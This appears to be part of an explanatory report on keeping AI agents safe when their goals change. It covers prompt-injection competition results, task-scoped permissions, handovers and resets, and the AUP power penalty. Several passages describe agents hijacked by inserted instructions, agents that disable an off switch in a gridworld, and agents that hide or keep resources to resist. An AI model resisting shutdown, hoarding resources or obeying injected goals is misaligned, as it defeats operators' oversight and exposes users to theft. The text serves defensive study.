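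The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers succeeded at least once against every model, and lists stealing a user's data and running malicious code among the things a hijacked agent might do.

Even a rate of 0.5% gives a persistent attacker about five successes in 1,000 attempts. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the attackers hadn't run out of ideas. When the organisers tried the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which 1.8 million attacks on agents based on 22 models produced over 60,000 policy violations.

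Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's figures for a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts were 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The two companies may not have used the same attacks, so these figures are better for comparing models from one company than for comparing the companies.

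Progress hasn't been uniform, though. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, inserted goals succeeded in 19.6% of attack runs on average. They succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 was still 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some of the tested situations must have been much harder to exploit than others.

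Safeguards outside the model can stop attacks that would otherwise succeed. In 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without Anthropic's product safeguards and never with them. One of these safeguards scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions.

Some published attack success rates are misleading. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored recorded runs and found a rate of 1.2%, compared with 21.7% under a looser scoring method. The looser method counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even for something else. For example, if the attacker wanted the agent to email a stranger, an agent that emailed its report to the operator would count as hijacked.

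### Permissions tied to a task

A model that follows an inserted goal does harm only if its permissions let it. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures separately whether models follow the goal and whether harm results. Five small models worked on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and read text containing a harmful instruction. The experiment recorded each model's next request and submitted it unchanged under different permissions. One set of credentials allowed any action. Three others, which used different security technologies, allowed only the actions and files that the task needed.

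The harmful request went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad credentials, depending on the model, and never with any of the task-scoped credentials. The models chose actions outside their task 2,054 times in all. The broad credentials allowed 1,649 of these, and the rest failed for other reasons. The models were just as easy to hijack in every condition, but the narrower permissions prevented their bad decisions from causing harm.

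None of the scoped credentials blocked a request the task allowed. However, a researcher had written the permissions by hand for each task, which a company with thousands of different tasks could hardly do. The main experiment also didn't check whether the models finished their jobs correctly. In a small extension using six tasks from another benchmark, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with scoped ones. The agents completed the user's task in 5 of the runs with broad permissions and 6 of the runs with scoped ones, so the narrower permissions didn't visibly reduce task completion, but the sample is too small to rule out a reduction.

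Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and choose which of 15 permissions to grant. Each permission counts for 1, 2 or 3 points of risk depending on how dangerous it is, and an agent with all 15 has 31 points. Limiting each agent to the permissions of its department removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%.

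But 23 of the 100 test tasks then lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this to fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version met both that target and the one for precision. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the permissions instead, 11% of tasks lost a permission they needed, compared with 21% for the small model alone at the same settings. Haiku also left agents with more permissions they didn't need, averaging 1.12 points of risk per task instead of 0.63.

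Task-scoped permissions give the least protection when the instruction that defines the task is harmful. If an operator, or a thief using the operator's account, asks the agent to transfer money abroad, the program will classify this as a task that needs permission to transfer money. Limits that don't depend on the task description, such as a fixed ceiling for each department or a ban on combining certain permissions, are more useful here.

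These limits also block some legitimate tasks. One of Noyan's rules stops most agents that can read the company's database from also sending requests to outside websites, because an agent with both permissions could leak data. Noyan applied such rules to everything a department's agents were allowed to do, as might happen if an attacker got past the program that reads the task. The rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in the three departments they affected, and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks there. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never used both permissions of the forbidden pair. A system that stepped in only when an agent tried to use the second permission would in principle have allowed those 56, but Noyan didn't test one.

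Permissions can also expire. Many companies already use tools that grant access for a limited time, but Noyan points out that these don't take the content of the task into account. If a password lasts 24 hours and the goal changes after one, the agent can use it for the new goal for another 23. Expiry is most useful when the operator has told the agent to stop, because a forgotten sub-agent loses its access even if nobody knows it exists. A company can cancel permissions at each goal switch and also set a time limit in case it misses some.

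Neither method recovers what the agent has already taken out of the system. Cancelling a password doesn't delete the files the agent copied with it, or the price lists still in its context.

### Handing over holdings and resetting the environment

In a *handover*, the agent sells, closes or returns the holdings it no longer needs before it starts its new job. The freight agent would shut down its servers, give up the line of credit and pass any half-finished negotiations to a colleague.

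It is risky to assume that an agent will deal with leftover resources just because its instructions imply that it should. Most of the models that took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini left old stocks unsold, although their prompt said they could sell. An agent may also have no incentive to clean up. Under current-goal scoring, closing a server adds nothing to its score, whether the goal is freight contracts before the switch or a market report after it. An agent that acts only to raise its score will skip the handover unless the designers reward that step separately.

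The agent also shouldn't be the only one to keep the list. It may forget a server, or deliberately leave one out if it has an incentive to resist. It is safer for the systems that issue passwords, credit and servers to record what they gave the agent, so that someone can compare this record with what the agent returned. The record would still omit anything the agent obtained elsewhere, such as an account it opened with an outside company.

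Resetting the environment is simpler. The operator deletes the agent's virtual computer and starts the next job on a new one. This removes local files, running programs and saved passwords without anyone having to list them, but it changes nothing outside the environment. The rented servers belong to another company and keep running, and a reset doesn't cancel a signed contract.

A reset also destroys useful work, as it did when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reset their web agent's browser.

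### Penalising gains in power

The methods so far take power back after the agent has gained it. A training penalty can discourage the agent from gaining it in the first place. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Their version also scales the penalty to what the agent can already do:

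R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

As before, Qᵢ is the agent's best total reward for another goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator makes the penalty measure proportional change.

Suppose there are three other goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and renting servers would raise each to 12. The total change is 6, which is 0.2 of the original total of 30. Multiplying this by a λ of 0.67, the default Turner and colleagues used, gives a penalty of about 0.13. The agent will rent the servers only if they add more than that to its reward for the current job.

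Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids:

- In *Options*, the agent should reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- In *Damage*, it should avoid bumping into a person.
- In *Correction*, it should let itself be switched off, even though it could disable the switch and reach its goal.
- In *Offset*, it earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and shouldn't then put the vase back to cancel out its effect on the world.
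- In *Interference*, it should let a pallet reach the person waiting for it.

The other goals were random. The table compares AUP with an agent that has no penalty and with altered versions of the method.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
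| AUP, comparing one step only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Penalty for losses of ability only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Comparison with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

*Correction* is the test most similar to changing an agent's goal. If the agent does nothing, someone will turn it off, leaving it unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the off switch therefore greatly increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty that covers only losses doesn't count this increase, so an agent with that penalty disables the off switch.

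The version that compares one step at a time fails for a different reason. Suppose one of the other goals is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the off-switch now makes this goal worth 250. Doing nothing now makes it worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of only 1, although the real choice is between 250 and being switched off. Planning several steps ahead solved this in a small grid, where the agent had a perfect model of its world. An agent that slowly builds up influence over months could be much harder to penalise correctly.

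AUP also gives the agent a reason to keep resources it already has. It compares each action with doing nothing from the present state, so once the agent has rented the servers, AUP penalizes returning them but not keeping them. In the example above, returning them would lower the value of each of the three goals from 12 to 10, a total change of 6/36, or about 0.17, and the penalty would be 0.11. The feature that stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt also discourages it from returning its servers. Designers who want both AUP and a handover would have to turn off the penalty during the handover or reward the agent enough to outweigh it.

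Choosing λ is difficult too. In these grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve anything else, so the penalty for finishing was λ. The reward for finishing was 1, so with λ above 1 the agent never completed its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists the lack of a principled way to set λ as one of AUP's three main limitations. The other two are that someone has to calculate the agent's best possible results for all the other goals, and that the method doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. Turner later applied AUP to larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life without making the agent worse at its task, but calculating what a freight agent could do with a set of passwords is much harder.

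### What to keep for the next goal

Taking away all of the agent's resources at each switch would be the safest policy against misuse, but the next legitimate job may need some of them. For example, a market report on freight would benefit from the price quotes the agent collected. The operator usually knows the next goal by the time of a handover, so they can let the agent keep what that job needs rather than averaging over every possible goal as POWER and the future-task reward do.

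The remaining resources might be useful for some later job that nobody has thought of yet. Let q be the chance that a legitimate goal will need a resource, and c the cost of getting it again. Let m be the chance that someone misuses it in the meantime, and h the harm this would do. Keeping the resource makes sense if

q · c > m · h.

Suppose q is 0.1, c is $2,000 and m is 0.001 for each of the freight agent's resources, so the expected benefit of keeping any of them is $200. If a thief could do $500,000 of damage with the line of credit, the expected harm is $500, so the agent should give up the line of credit. If a leaked set of price quotes would do $10,000 of damage, the expected harm is $10, so the agent should keep the quotes.

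The operator can also reduce the harm without giving up the resource. A $50,000 spending limit on the line of credit would lower the expected harm to $50, which makes the credit worth keeping. Better resistance to inserted goals lowers m, so a company that moves its agent to a more robust model can leave it with more resources for the same expected harm. But m is hard to estimate because it depends on both how many people try to misuse the agent and how often they succeed.

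Suspending a resource is often better than keeping or destroying it. The company can block the suppliers' passwords while the agent writes its report and restore them if a later job needs them, without asking the suppliers for new ones. The agent must not be able to restore the passwords itself, because an inserted goal could make it do so. Someone then has to approve each request to restore them, which causes delays. If Noyan's 23% were typical, almost a quarter of jobs would wait for someone to restore a permission.
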